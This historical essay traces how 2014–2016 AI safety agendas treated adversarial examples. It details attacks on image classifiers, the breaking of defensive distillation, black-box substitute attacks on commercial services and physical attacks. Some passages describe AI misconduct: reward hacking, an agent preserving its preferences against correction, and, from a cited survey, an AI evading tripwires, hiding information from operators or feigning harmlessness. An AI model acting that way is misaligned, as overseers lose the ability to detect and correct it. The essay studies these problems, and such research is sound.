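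Unlike the altered digit, the mechanical figures raise a question about what the operators meant that a person would notice. A system that asks only about differences it classes as important would never ask about a faint pattern of noise. Asking about each input separately could take more than 100,000 questions for a single colour photograph, and the attacks work by changing many inputs at once. Soares and Fallenstein expected an intelligent agent to use its intelligence to choose its questions, since it takes little knowledge of people to see that they care more about whether the figures are human than about whether there is a breeze. The image experiments, however, gave reason to doubt that a learned model would be able to identify its own weak points.

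The agenda refers readers to a supporting report by Soares, *The Value Learning Problem*, for a fuller treatment of ambiguity. It also cites the report on how to model an operator's preferences and how to build world models from sense data. This rating covers only the agenda, which raises worries about behaviour outside the test setting and about gaps in training data, and argues for both without adversarial examples. It is therefore at the second level of uptake, a similar worry without the evidence.

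### Why computer vision could wait

The omission resulted at least partly from how Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics. They wanted problems that researchers could start on at once, that few people were already studying, and that would help with safe systems more than with intelligent systems in general. They left out program verification, which they call absolutely crucial, because an active community was already working on it. They might have left out adversarial examples for the same reason, since researchers at Google and elsewhere had begun to study them, though that community was still small at the end of 2014.

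Their remaining test was whether people could safely leave a problem to advanced AI systems. They expected early versions of these systems to do much of the later research, so the urgent problems were the ones the systems could not be trusted to solve. An agent with a reason to deceive its programmers, for example, should not design the safeguards against deception. They thought computer vision could be left to such systems, because an agent with almost any goal needs to see accurately and therefore has a reason to fix flaws in its own vision.

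*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a revised version of the agenda, develops the point by arguing that a sufficiently capable automated engineer could do sound work on vision even if its own visual abilities were poor at first.

This is a reasonable argument about perception as a tool. An agent that wants to deliver a parcel and mistakes a wall for a road will fail, and it then has good reason to find out why. The argument is less convincing when it assumes that the agent will notice the mistake. GoogLeNet was far more confident in its wrong label for the altered panda image than in its correct label for the original, so its output gave no indication of a mistake. Better performance on ordinary images had not made networks resistant to adversarial examples either.

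The argument fails when the learned model defines the goal. Suppose an agent learns from examples which outcomes are good, as the agenda proposes, and its classifier gives a high score to an outcome that people would find worthless. The agent has no reason to correct this error, since the outcome is excellent by its own standard. Soares and Fallenstein themselves observe that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not then give up contraception, and that agents have reasons to preserve their existing preferences. People could safely leave the agent to correct a flaw in its model of roads, but not the same flaw in its model of what is good.

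A powerful agent would also search for the outcomes that its classifier scores highest, which is close to what an attacker does with an image, except that nobody intends to deceive the classifier. The agenda contains every part of this argument except the experimental result that would have made it concrete. Applying that result here seems obvious only in hindsight, because it meant treating a flaw in small image classifiers as a likely flaw in learned values, but Szegedy and colleagues had already published all the evidence it required by December 2014.

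Another reason to set such experiments aside was that nobody knew how a smarter-than-human system would work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted results that would hold whether it arrived in ten years or in a hundred. On that view, a defect in the networks of 2013 might be gone long before it mattered. But linear classifiers had the same defect, which suggested that it was not limited to one design.

### Four kinds of robustness

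The shorter of the FLI documents, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, covers many more topics than MIRI's agenda, including unemployment, autonomous weapons and the law on driverless cars. Its technical part divides robustness into four areas. None of the document's 95 references concerns adversarial examples, so the last column of the table is an inference about where they would have belonged.

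| Area | Question | Examples in the document | Where adversarial examples would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | How can one prove that a system has certain formal properties? | An operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness | Proving that no small perturbation changes a label |
| Validity | How can one avoid unwanted behaviour in a system that meets its formal requirements? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt in order to collect it again | An assumption about the inputs fails when an attacker chooses them |
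| Security | How can one prevent deliberate manipulation by outsiders? | The Heartbleed software bug; intrusion detection | An outsider manipulates the system through its inputs |
| Control | How can people keep control of a system once it is running? | The handover between automated and human driving | A confident wrong answer gives the human no cue to step in |

The mathematics of adversarial examples comes closest to the document's description of a verification theorem, which opens the part on validity. Such a theorem guarantees that a system's behaviour will meet requirements ψ, provided that its environment satisfies assumptions φ. For an image classifier, φ might be that the pictures come from the same source as the training set, and ψ that at least 99% of the labels are right. An attacker makes φ false. A designer who wanted protection would have to prove a different requirement for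 each image x:

f(x + η) = f(x) for every η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε

Szegedy and colleagues multiplied bounds on each layer, which leads to a theorem of this kind, but for AlexNet it covered only perturbations too small to be useful. The document cites three earlier works on verifying neural networks and adds that much remains to be done, so it already had a place for the problem.

It also discusses the guarantees that statistical learning theory offers. These are called "probably approximately correct" bounds and have the form

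P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is an error rate, no longer the size of a perturbation, and δ is the chance that the training sample was misleading. The writers object that such bounds mostly assume independent examples from a single source, which they call somewhat unrealistic, and that even then the bounds require prohibitively large samples. Both objections are sound, but the image experiments pointed to a third, which is that the error rate in the formula is an average, so even a perfect guarantee of this type would not cover the worst case.

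### A security section without hostile inputs

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* defines security as preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", which covers adversarial images, but the section that follows does not mention inputs that fool a learned model. It deals with flaws in ordinary software and with a military research programme on hardware and software that would make such flaws harder to exploit. It discusses machine learning only as a tool, saying that attackers will probably use it in cyber-attacks and suggesting that defenders could use it to detect intrusions, analyse malicious programs or find weaknesses in code.

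Here the writers overlooked a literature much older than the image experiments. Barreno and colleagues had asked in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, and in 2013 Biggio and colleagues had got malicious PDF files past a learned detector by adding a handful of keywords. By the standards of security research at the time, recommending learned detectors without mentioning that attackers can evade them was an omission, and a reader could have noticed it without following deep learning.

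The long-term part of the agenda proposes "containers" for AI systems whose behaviour might be undesirable, which would require defending against attacks from inside a system as well as from outside. It also suggests that, from a cryptographic perspective, the contest between attack and defence appears to favour the defender. For learned classifiers, the evidence so far favoured the attacker. Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples for every kind of network they tried, and in December 2014 Gu and Rigazio had shown that adding a promising defence to a network made the combined system easier to fool than the network alone.

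The passage closest to adversarial examples, under long-term validity, is about how learned representations of high-level human concepts would generalise, or fail to, "in radically new contexts", and it notes that little work exists on the topic. It also refers to guarantees for machine learning as already highlighted under short-term validity, but the relevant discussion is under verification instead. A paragraph may have been moved or cut between drafts.

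"Little work" was a fair description of research on how a concept such as "person" or "harm" carries over to a radically changed world, but less fair of research on learned concepts in general. Szegedy and colleagues had found failures without any new context, in images that a person could not tell from the originals. A research programme that looked only at radically new contexts would have missed these failures. The document therefore also belongs at the second level, because it expresses a real concern about learned concepts and another about hostile manipulation, but connects neither to the experiments that were relevant to both.

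### One item in the longer survey

FLI's other document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, builds on the shorter one and adds many specific questions from the institute's staff and others. Szegedy and colleagues' paper is number 121 of its 137 references and is cited once, in a section on safe and unsafe agent architectures. Four questions in that section concern particular kinds of system. One is about failures in OpenCog and Sigma, two existing designs for general AI, and another is about AI modelled on the brain. A four-sentence item on deep learning comes between them.

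Under this item, researchers would analyse how the "discontinuity/instability" of deep learning can affect deep reinforcement learning, what new classes of risk could result, and how easily people could reduce them. They would also evaluate a proposed safeguard in which an agent needs at least two distinct perspectives on a situation before it decides what the situation is.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. In a common design, a deep network takes in an image and scores each possible action, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. Suppose a driving agent scores braking at 5.2 and accelerating at 5.1. A perturbation that lowers the braking score and raises the accelerating score by slightly more than 0.05 each makes the agent accelerate. Unlike a classifier's wrong label, this mistake changes what the agent sees next. The agent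 may end up in situations unlike any in its training, where it would perform badly even without an attacker.

The survey raises the question of what the risks are but does not answer it, so it lacks the explanation of mechanism and harm that defines the fourth level. However, it sets a task definite enough for the fifth level. A researcher in 2015 could have trained an agent, altered its images, counted how often its actions changed, then added the proposed check and counted again. This makes the survey the only one of the three documents to turn adversarial examples into a research problem. The scale measures the kind of use, not the amount. The survey gives adversarial examples only four sentences in 34 pages, compared with about three pages on containing a hostile AI.

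### Would two perspectives have helped?

Evidence about the proposed safeguard already existed. If the two perspectives are two networks classifying the same image, an attacker who fools one will often fool the other. Szegedy and colleagues had found this even for networks trained on different halves of the data, when they enlarged the perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had tested an ensemble of twelve networks, which misclassified most digits altered to fool all twelve.

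These results do not settle whether the check would have worked. An ensemble has to give an answer, but an agent that waits for agreement is safe whenever the two networks disagree, even if both are wrong. The check would therefore have stopped some attacks, though the agent would sometimes have refused to decide. A second camera angle or another type of sensor might have worked better, since the attacker would have had to deceive both at once. Nobody in the image literature had tested that by then, and it would have made a worthwhile first project.

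The same section on control contains a related question, whether high uncertainty and an agent's "respect for the unknown" could work as a safety mechanism. Such an agent would hold back when it was unsure. But adversarial images often raised a network's confidence, so the mechanism would fail when the agent most needed it, unless researchers first made that confidence reliable. The survey does not link the two questions.

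### Other connections the survey leaves unmade

The image experiments would have changed how several other questions looked in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, including one about tripwires, which are automatic alarms that shut a system down if it seems to be escaping. The survey raises the risk that an AI could read the source code of its tripwires and find ways round them. This is an adaptive attack with the AI as the attacker, though the survey doesn't use the term. It applies to software the idea that a defence has to survive an opponent who knows how it works. If a tripwire were itself a learned model, the attacks of 2013 would have been directly relevant.

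They also consider hostile data, asking whether terminal emulators, the programs that display a computer's text output, are safe to use on an AI's log files, and whether an AI could use special control characters to hide information from its operators. In both cases the AI produces the hostile data, and the target is ordinary software or the person reading the screen.

Another passage in the survey is about deception. A contained AI might pretend to be harmless to gain trust, so the survey calls for ways to read its beliefs and goals from the outside. The survey uses only the second half of the paper it cites, but the first half is relevant here. It claims that single units mean no more than random combinations of them. The evidence for this was weak, but the claim was a warning to anyone hoping to read a network unit by unit.

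Another passage may help explain why the experiments received so little space. The writers report an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that the problem of controlling AI changes fundamentally when systems surpass human ability. If so, experiments on weaker systems cannot establish that a control method is safe, and researchers need deductive arguments before testing makes sense. A reader who accepted this would give little weight to a reassuring experiment, but would have much less reason to ignore an alarming one, because there is little reason to trust a method on a strong system if it already fails on a weak one.

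### From the survey to the published article

The survey's introduction addresses "potential grantees" and encourages them to approach FLI with relevant topics missing from its list. The item on deep learning was thus an invitation to propose work that FLI might fund, which gave it more practical weight than a citation in an essay.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published a revised version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* in the fourth issue of *AI Magazine* for 2015. By then, the open letter based on it had more than 8,000 signatures. They added a question about whether terrorists would favour autonomous weapons, extended a remark about why a literal reading of the law makes a poor goal, and answered critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI". They left the security section almost unchanged, along with the sentence about how little work had been done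 on learned concepts. None of the 85 references is to a paper on adversarial examples.

The omission had a fair excuse in January 2015, when much of the best evidence was only weeks old, but not by the fourth issue of the year. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and one of the article's authors, also had a closer link to the evidence than most. The survey's acknowledgements list him among the people who contributed further research questions. That doesn't show that he had read the item on deep learning, let alone written it, but the reference was available inside the institute, in a companion document, while he and his co-authors were revising the article that left it out.

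## November 2015 to 2016: broken defences, attacks without access to the model, and printed images

In November 2015, the same month that two groups published the min-max objective, a third group announced a defence that seemed to work far better. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that their method, defensive distillation, cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. For eight months nobody published an attack that defeated it, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared during that time.

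### How defensive distillation works

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a large one assigned to each label. These probabilities contain more information than the correct label alone. If the large network gives a badly written digit a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1, the small network learns that 7s and 1s look alike. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size because they wanted to make the network resist attacks.

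The method relies on the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the scores z₁ to z_k into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_k/T))

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose that three labels have scores of 20, 10 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first label gets a probability of more than 99.99%. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. Defensive distillation has four steps:

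1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design, still at that temperature, to reproduce these probabilities.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Papernot and colleagues expected the second network's output to change more gently around each training image, which would leave an attacker with smaller gradients to follow. They tested it with an attack of their own that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack ranks pixels by how much they favour a chosen wrong label over the other labels, changes the best ones, and repeats until the network gives that label or the attack has changed 112 input values. They tried all nine wrong labels on 100 images from each collection:

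| Temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points, but it made the gradients much smaller. The number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 out of 10,000 without distillation to 7,908 after distillation at a temperature of 100. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother.

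They acknowledged that other attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, might still succeed. But they claimed that the defence would not start an arms race, because they could not see how an attacker who knew about it would adapt.

### Why the attack had failed

A gradient of 10⁻⁴⁰ should have raised suspicion, because these programs calculate with 32-bit numbers, which round anything much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* traced the tiny gradients to the change of temperature. Training at a temperature of 100 divides every score by 100, so the network compensates by learning to produce scores about 100 times larger. They measured the sum of the absolute values of a network's scores, which averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it.

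When the temperature returns to 1, these scores are no longer scaled down. If the correct label's score is 10 higher than another label's, the other label's probability is about 0.00005. If it is 1,000 higher, the computer stores that probability as exactly zero. Small changes to the pixels leave it at zero, so the gradient is also zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow, even if a misclassified image is close by.

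Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again before computing the gradient. This does not change which score is highest, so the network gives every image the same label, but the gradients become usable. They also simplified how the attack ranks pixels. The repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of digits and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner point out that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. The results still show that the 0.45% figure was due to a fault in the old attack, not to the security of the network.

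On 19 July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that distillation also protected against the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner later found the same, even after dividing the scores, and could not explain why. This protection does not prevent an attacker from choosing a different method.

### The attacks of August 2016

A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented attacks that needed no special repair for distilled networks. They kept the form of the 2013 search but replaced its training loss, which depends on the softmax. Carlini and Wagner compared seven options for this term and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. They chose one based on the scores themselves:

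minimise ‖η‖₂² + c·f(x + η), where f(x′) = max(highest other score − score of the wanted label, −κ)

If the attacker wants the label "cat", which scores 3, while "dog" has the highest score, 8, then f is 5. It falls steadily as the gap closes, however large the scores are. With κ set to 0, f reaches zero as soon as the two scores are equal. From then on, the search only has to make the change smaller, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes as an advantage. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest constant c that still produced the wanted label.

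They adapted the attack to two other measures of size. To change as few pixels as possible, they ran the search repeatedly and each time froze the pixel that contributed least. For the max norm, they penalised only changes above a threshold and lowered the threshold step by step. All three attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. The table gives the average size of the change for a randomly chosen wrong label, from a revised version of the paper:

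| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 norm | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Max norm | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where it nearly doubled two of the three measures of the size of the change needed to fool the network. Still, a max norm of 0.023 is only about six brightness steps out of 255. Raising the temperature made no difference to the size of the change needed on MNIST, although it had steadily reduced the success of the old attack.

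Raising κ makes the attack continue until the wrong label leads by a wide margin. Carlini and Wagner used this to test transfer. With κ at 40, nearly all the digits they had altered to fool an ordinary network also fooled a distilled one, so the attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients.

### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack proves only that one search did not find a harmful input. Carlini and Wagner therefore advised designers to find out why an attack fails on their defence and whether somebody could adapt the attack to succeed. They also recommended checking that high-confidence adversarial examples from an unprotected network do not transfer to the protected one.

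Researchers could have learned this lesson earlier. Biggio and colleagues had encountered the same false robustness in 2013, and Gu and Rigazio had broken their own defence with an adaptive attack in December 2014. Papernot and colleagues cited Gu and Rigazio's result in the distillation paper but did not put their own defence through a comparable test.

### Attacking a model through its answers

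In February 2016, Papernot and several of the same colleagues, now joined by Goodfellow, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the network. The attacker in Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues' *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles* (2016) can only submit images and read the label that comes back. The attack uses these answers to train a substitute, a network of the attacker's own:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as 100 handwritten digits.
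2. Ask the target to label them, and train the substitute on the answers.
3. For each image, use the substitute's gradient to find the direction in which its score for that label changes fastest. Add a copy of the image moved a small step in that direction.
4. Have the target label the new images, retrain the substitute on the whole collection, and repeat.
5. Apply the fast gradient sign method to the finished substitute, and send the altered images to the target.

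The third step keeps the number of queries down. Labels are most informative where a small change to an image might alter the model's answer, so the attacker queries images there instead of sampling them at random. The collection doubles in each round and reaches 6,400 images after six rounds.

Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier trained by a service of the start-up MetaMind. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits as training data but could not see the classifier's design. It labelled 94.97% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 81.2% for their substitute model. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the digits altered to fool the substitute. With a limit of 0.1, it mislabelled 14.86%. Papernot and colleagues describe the changes as hard for people to distinguish, but 0.3 is almost a third of the brightness range.

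They repeated the experiment with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The new substitute recognised fewer than half of the MNIST test digits, but 83.08% of the altered digits still fooled MetaMind. The MetaMind success rates in the two experiments seem to cover only digits that had already fooled the substitute, which were 85% of the test digits in the first experiment and 54% in the second. If so, the attack worked on about 72% and 45% of all test digits, respectively.

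Biggio and colleagues had also attacked a substitute in 2013, but the first version of the 2016 paper does not cite them. What was new was a public service as the target and an efficient way to choose the queries. In May, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the attack to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). A later revision of the February paper gives error rates for these services at the same limit of 0.3:

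| Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with a refined choice of queries | 95.83% | 97.72% |

Both classifiers misclassified about 8% of ordinary digits. The substitute in these experiments was a logistic regression. Amazon's classifier was also one, according to its documentation, and this similarity probably helped the attack. The 2005 attack on spam filters needed far more queries, but it was also designed to find a nearly minimal disguise.

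All these services had trained their classifiers on digits that the researchers supplied. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) contrasts the Google service of 2016 with Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own data and offered ready to use. The 2016 results therefore show that keeping a model's weights secret is poor protection, but not that anyone had fooled a finished commercial product for recognising photographs.

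The revised paper also includes tests of two defences on local networks. Distilled networks resisted the fast gradient sign method when Papernot and colleagues used the networks' own gradients, but failed at every distillation temperature against images made with a substitute. They then tried adversarial training with changes of 0.15 and attacked with changes of 0.3. The attack succeeded on 10.12% of digits with the network's own gradients and on 38.54% with a substitute's. An attacker who knows less should not do better, so this result means the defence hid the useful gradients without removing the errors, which Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking. When they trained with changes of 0.3 instead, the substitute attack succeeded on only 1.31% of digits.

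### Printed photographs and eyeglass frames

So far, attackers had given their altered files directly to the classifier. A robot or a car receives images through a camera, which adds blur, noise and colour shifts that might destroy a delicate perturbation. In July 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio tested this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed adversarial images and photographed the prints with a phone. Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, still mislabelled a significant fraction of the photographs. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the three researchers also fooled an open-source phone app with printed images, so the effect survived both the camera and the transfer to another program.

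Kurakin and colleagues knew Inception v3's weights when they made the images, and they attacked flat prints rather than solid objects seen from changing angles. They did not adjust the perturbations for the effects of printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) suggests that this adjustment matters. It repeated the experiment on a small scale, with six printed images and changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps. Printing destroyed the perturbations from standard attacks, and the network labelled the photographs correctly. When the attack calculation accounted for printing and photographing, the network's accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

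In October 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues showed that an adversarial perturbation printed as a coloured pattern on eyeglass frames could make face-recognition networks fail to identify the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. The pattern was visible, but an onlooker would see only an odd pair of glasses. This attack is more practical than an imperceptible change to every pixel, because the attacker controls the frames but not the rest of the scene. The tests involved only a few people, under controlled lighting.

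### One pattern for many images, and a misleading success

In the same month, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published their universal perturbation, the single pattern that works on most photographs. They computed it by going through a set of photographs several times. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a photograph's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then shrank the pattern back within the permitted size. They found each extra change with DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats until the label changes.

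An attacker needs a network's weights to compute a universal perturbation, but can then add the same pattern to any picture without further calculation. The attacker could therefore prepare it before knowing what a camera will see. The original version made the network give a wrong label but did not let the attacker choose which one.

In November 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported adversarial training on ImageNet, a far larger dataset than the handwritten digits used in 2014. The training made a large network much more resistant to single-step attacks, but not to attacks that take many smaller steps. Strangely, some networks did better on adversarial images than on ordinary ones.

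This happened because the fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. Images of pandas and gibbons therefore receive systematically different patterns, and a network trained on many of them can learn to identify the correct label from the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They avoided it by computing the perturbation without the correct label, for example by pushing the image towards the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The 2014 training had also used correct labels, but it shows no sign of label leaking, since the retrained network still did much worse on adversarial digits than on ordinary ones.

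### The state of knowledge on 1 June 2016

| Question | Published by 1 June 2016 | Published later in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker succeed without the weights? | Yes, against digit classifiers on three commercial services (February and May) | The same attack gets past distillation |
| Does any defence work? | Distillation stops the one attack its inventors tried (November 2015) | Two papers break it (July and August) |
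| Do the errors survive a camera? | No published test | Yes, for printed images (July) and eyeglass frames (October) |
| Can one perturbation fool a network on most photographs? | Predicted from the linear explanation (2014) | Yes (October) |
| Does adversarial training work on large photograph collections? | Results only for digits and small images | Yes against single-step attacks, but not against longer ones (November) |

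Anyone who checked the literature that day could no longer assume that an attacker needs inside knowledge, and had good reason to think that most kinds of classifier were vulnerable. They could also reasonably have believed that a solution was near. To doubt distillation, they would have had to notice that its inventors had tried only one attack, and remember what had happened to Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder. A specialist might have done both, but that is a lot to expect of someone writing a broad agenda.

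A claim on 1 June that adversarial images threatened machines that use cameras would have been speculation, although Papernot and colleagues had already used driverless cars as their example of the danger. Goodfellow worked on both the substitute attack and the printed images, so people close to him may have heard of the camera results before July. Without evidence that they did, it is fair to treat the results as known only from their publication.

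## The machine-learning safety agendas of June and July 2016

In late June 2016, before defensive distillation had been broken, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released the first of the central agendas to explain how adversarial examples could lead a capable agent to do harm. Olah (2016) announced it on 22 June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, describing most earlier discussion of AI risk as hypothetical and speculative and calling for work grounded in real machine-learning research. Five weeks later, MIRI released its second agenda, drawing on some of the same experiments but placing less trust in the available remedy.

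### An agenda about accidents

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. They sort its possible accidents by what went wrong:

- The designers chose the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because nobody penalised that (a negative side effect), or closes its eyes because they rewarded it for seeing no mess (reward hacking).
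- The designers know the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. The robot can't ask about every object it finds, so it may throw away somebody's phone. The paper calls this the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective is right, but the robot learns from too little data or the wrong data. It puts a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting (unsafe exploration), or uses methods from an office on a factory floor (distributional shift).

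Dario Amodei explained his motives in an interview reproduced in Conn's *Transcript* (2016). He had worked on speech recognisers that did very well on clean recordings of unaccented Americans and terribly on accents or noise. He had also found that the research on such failures was scattered across largely unconnected literatures. He found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings thought-provoking, but believed that machine-learning researchers should for now stick to existing kinds of system. Image classifiers were therefore relevant to his agenda, as they had not been to MIRI's in 2014.

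Four of the paper's 170 references are to work on adversarial or fooling images. The table shows where Amodei and colleagues use them.

| Part of the paper | Use of the image experiments | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Security, one of several concerns outside the paper's subject | Papernot and colleagues (February 2016) |
| Reward hacking, causes | A way for a learned reward to go wrong | Szegedy and colleagues; Goodfellow and colleagues |
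| Reward hacking, remedies | Adversarial training as a partial defence | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Distributional change | None | None |
| Related efforts, security | What a malicious adversary can do | Papernot and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues |

Ignorance probably does not explain the gaps. The acknowledgements thank Ilya Sutskever for detailed feedback, and Wojciech Zaremba and Ian Goodfellow for discussions and comments. All three co-wrote the 2013 paper that reported adversarial examples in deep networks, though the acknowledgements do not record what advice anyone gave. The security entry also cites the 2010 journal article by Barreno and colleagues, so the writers knew of the older literature that the Future of Life Institute's documents had overlooked.

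### How a learned reward inherits the weakness

Amodei and colleagues list six causes of reward hacking, and they discuss adversarial examples under the one they call "abstract rewards". A reward for a clean office has to refer to concepts such as "clean", which nobody can write down as an exact rule. A neural network may have to learn these concepts, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. More broadly, a learned reward that depends on many variables may be far too high along at least one of them, and an agent could exploit that.

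The whole passage is three sentences long, but it removes the need for an attacker. Write R̂ for the learned reward. The two searches are then:

- the attacker: choose η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε to maximise score(x + η)
- the agent: choose an available action a to maximise R̂(outcome of a)

An agent can exploit errors in its reward estimate R̂ without intending to deceive or knowing that the errors exist, by trying many actions and keeping those that score well. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about a software bug in a reward function, which to the agent is just part of how the environment works. They write that the system in some sense "has an adversarial relationship with its reward function".

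The agent also has more freedom than the attacker, because it may pursue any outcome it can reach, while an adversarial image must stay within ε of a real one. Its search is closer to that of Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary program, which kept any image that raised the network's score, whatever it looked like. The resulting fooling images were a small case of reward hacking through a learned score. They were published eighteen months before the agenda, yet Amodei and colleagues cite the paper only as an example of what a malicious adversary can do.

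### The best of a million options

A short calculation shows how maximising a learned reward selects for its errors. Suppose an agent can choose among a million options. Each has a true value V to people, and its learned reward is R = V + E, where E is the error. V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The standard deviation of R is then √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The largest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution is 4.86 on average, so the highest measured reward is about 4.86 × 1.41 = 6.88. Because V and E have equal spread, they contribute equally to any given R on average:

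E[V | R] = R/2

(The E with square brackets means "average".) The agent therefore picks an option with a score near 6.9 and gets a true value of only 3.44. The rest is error. The calculation gives the following averages for different numbers of options:

| Options | Highest measured reward | True value of that option | Error | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
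| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

A designer who tested the reward on randomly chosen options would find an average error of zero. The reward is too high on average only when the agent picks the highest-scoring option, and the overestimate grows as the agent considers more options. Better search therefore makes the reward a less reliable measure of what the agent has achieved.

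### Where the example is too kind

In this example, more search still produces better outcomes, because true value rises along with error. The designer can also fix the problem by making the reward more accurate. If the error has a standard deviation of s, its share of the winning score is s²/(1 + s²), which drops from a half to about 1% when s falls from 1 to 0.1. But adversarial examples occur in models whose average error is already low.

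Suppose instead that the reward is exactly right except for one option in 100,000, where it is 20 too high. Among a million options, about ten will have this error. The agent will choose the best of the ten, with a measured reward of about 21.5 and a true value of about 1.5. With a perfect reward, it would have chosen an option with a true value of 4.86. A test on 1,000 random options would miss the flaw 99% of the time.

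The example also assumes that the agent draws its options at random. A directed search can find errors that random draws almost never produce. In the earlier example of a linear score for a photograph, the best of a million random patterns would shift the score by about 0.13, but the pattern that follows the signs of the weights shifts it by 10.5.

The error in a measured reward may not be independent of the true value. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded for using cleaning supplies, because it normally uses more of them when it cleans more. The robot pours bleach down the drain. The same action raises the measured reward and does the harm, so strong optimisation can leave people worse off than a random choice would.

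There were good reasons to doubt the argument in 2016. A robot acts through motors and cannot set each pixel of its camera image, and no published experiment had shown that a perturbation could survive a camera. But an agent that plans by scoring imagined outcomes passes them directly to its reward function. Amodei and colleagues conceded that in simple systems the problem might not occur, or that designers could correct it without much harm. Researchers mostly tested learned rewards for this kind of exploitation later, so the argument was then an inference from image classifiers.

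### The proposed remedies

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten approaches to reward hacking. The one aimed at adversarial examples, "counterexample resistance", consisted of adversarial training, suitable design choices and weight uncertainty (learning a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one). They did not recommend defensive distillation, although its published results looked much better at the time.

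"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats adversarial training as a partial remedy for reward hacking, because adversarial examples are only one form of it. The paper does not mention that the remedy was also partial against adversarial examples themselves, since Goodfellow and colleagues' retrained network still misclassified 17.9% of adversarial digits. The remaining errors matter more in a reward function than in a photo classifier. An agent looking for the highest reward needs only one large error, so removing most of them may not change its choice.

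The attack papers also bear on several of the other suggestions:

- Adversarial reward functions. A second agent looks for situations that the first claims are good but that a person would label as bad. This extends the idea of adversarial training from altered images to whole situations. Amodei and colleagues note that the checking agent would have to be, in a subtle sense, the more powerful of the two.
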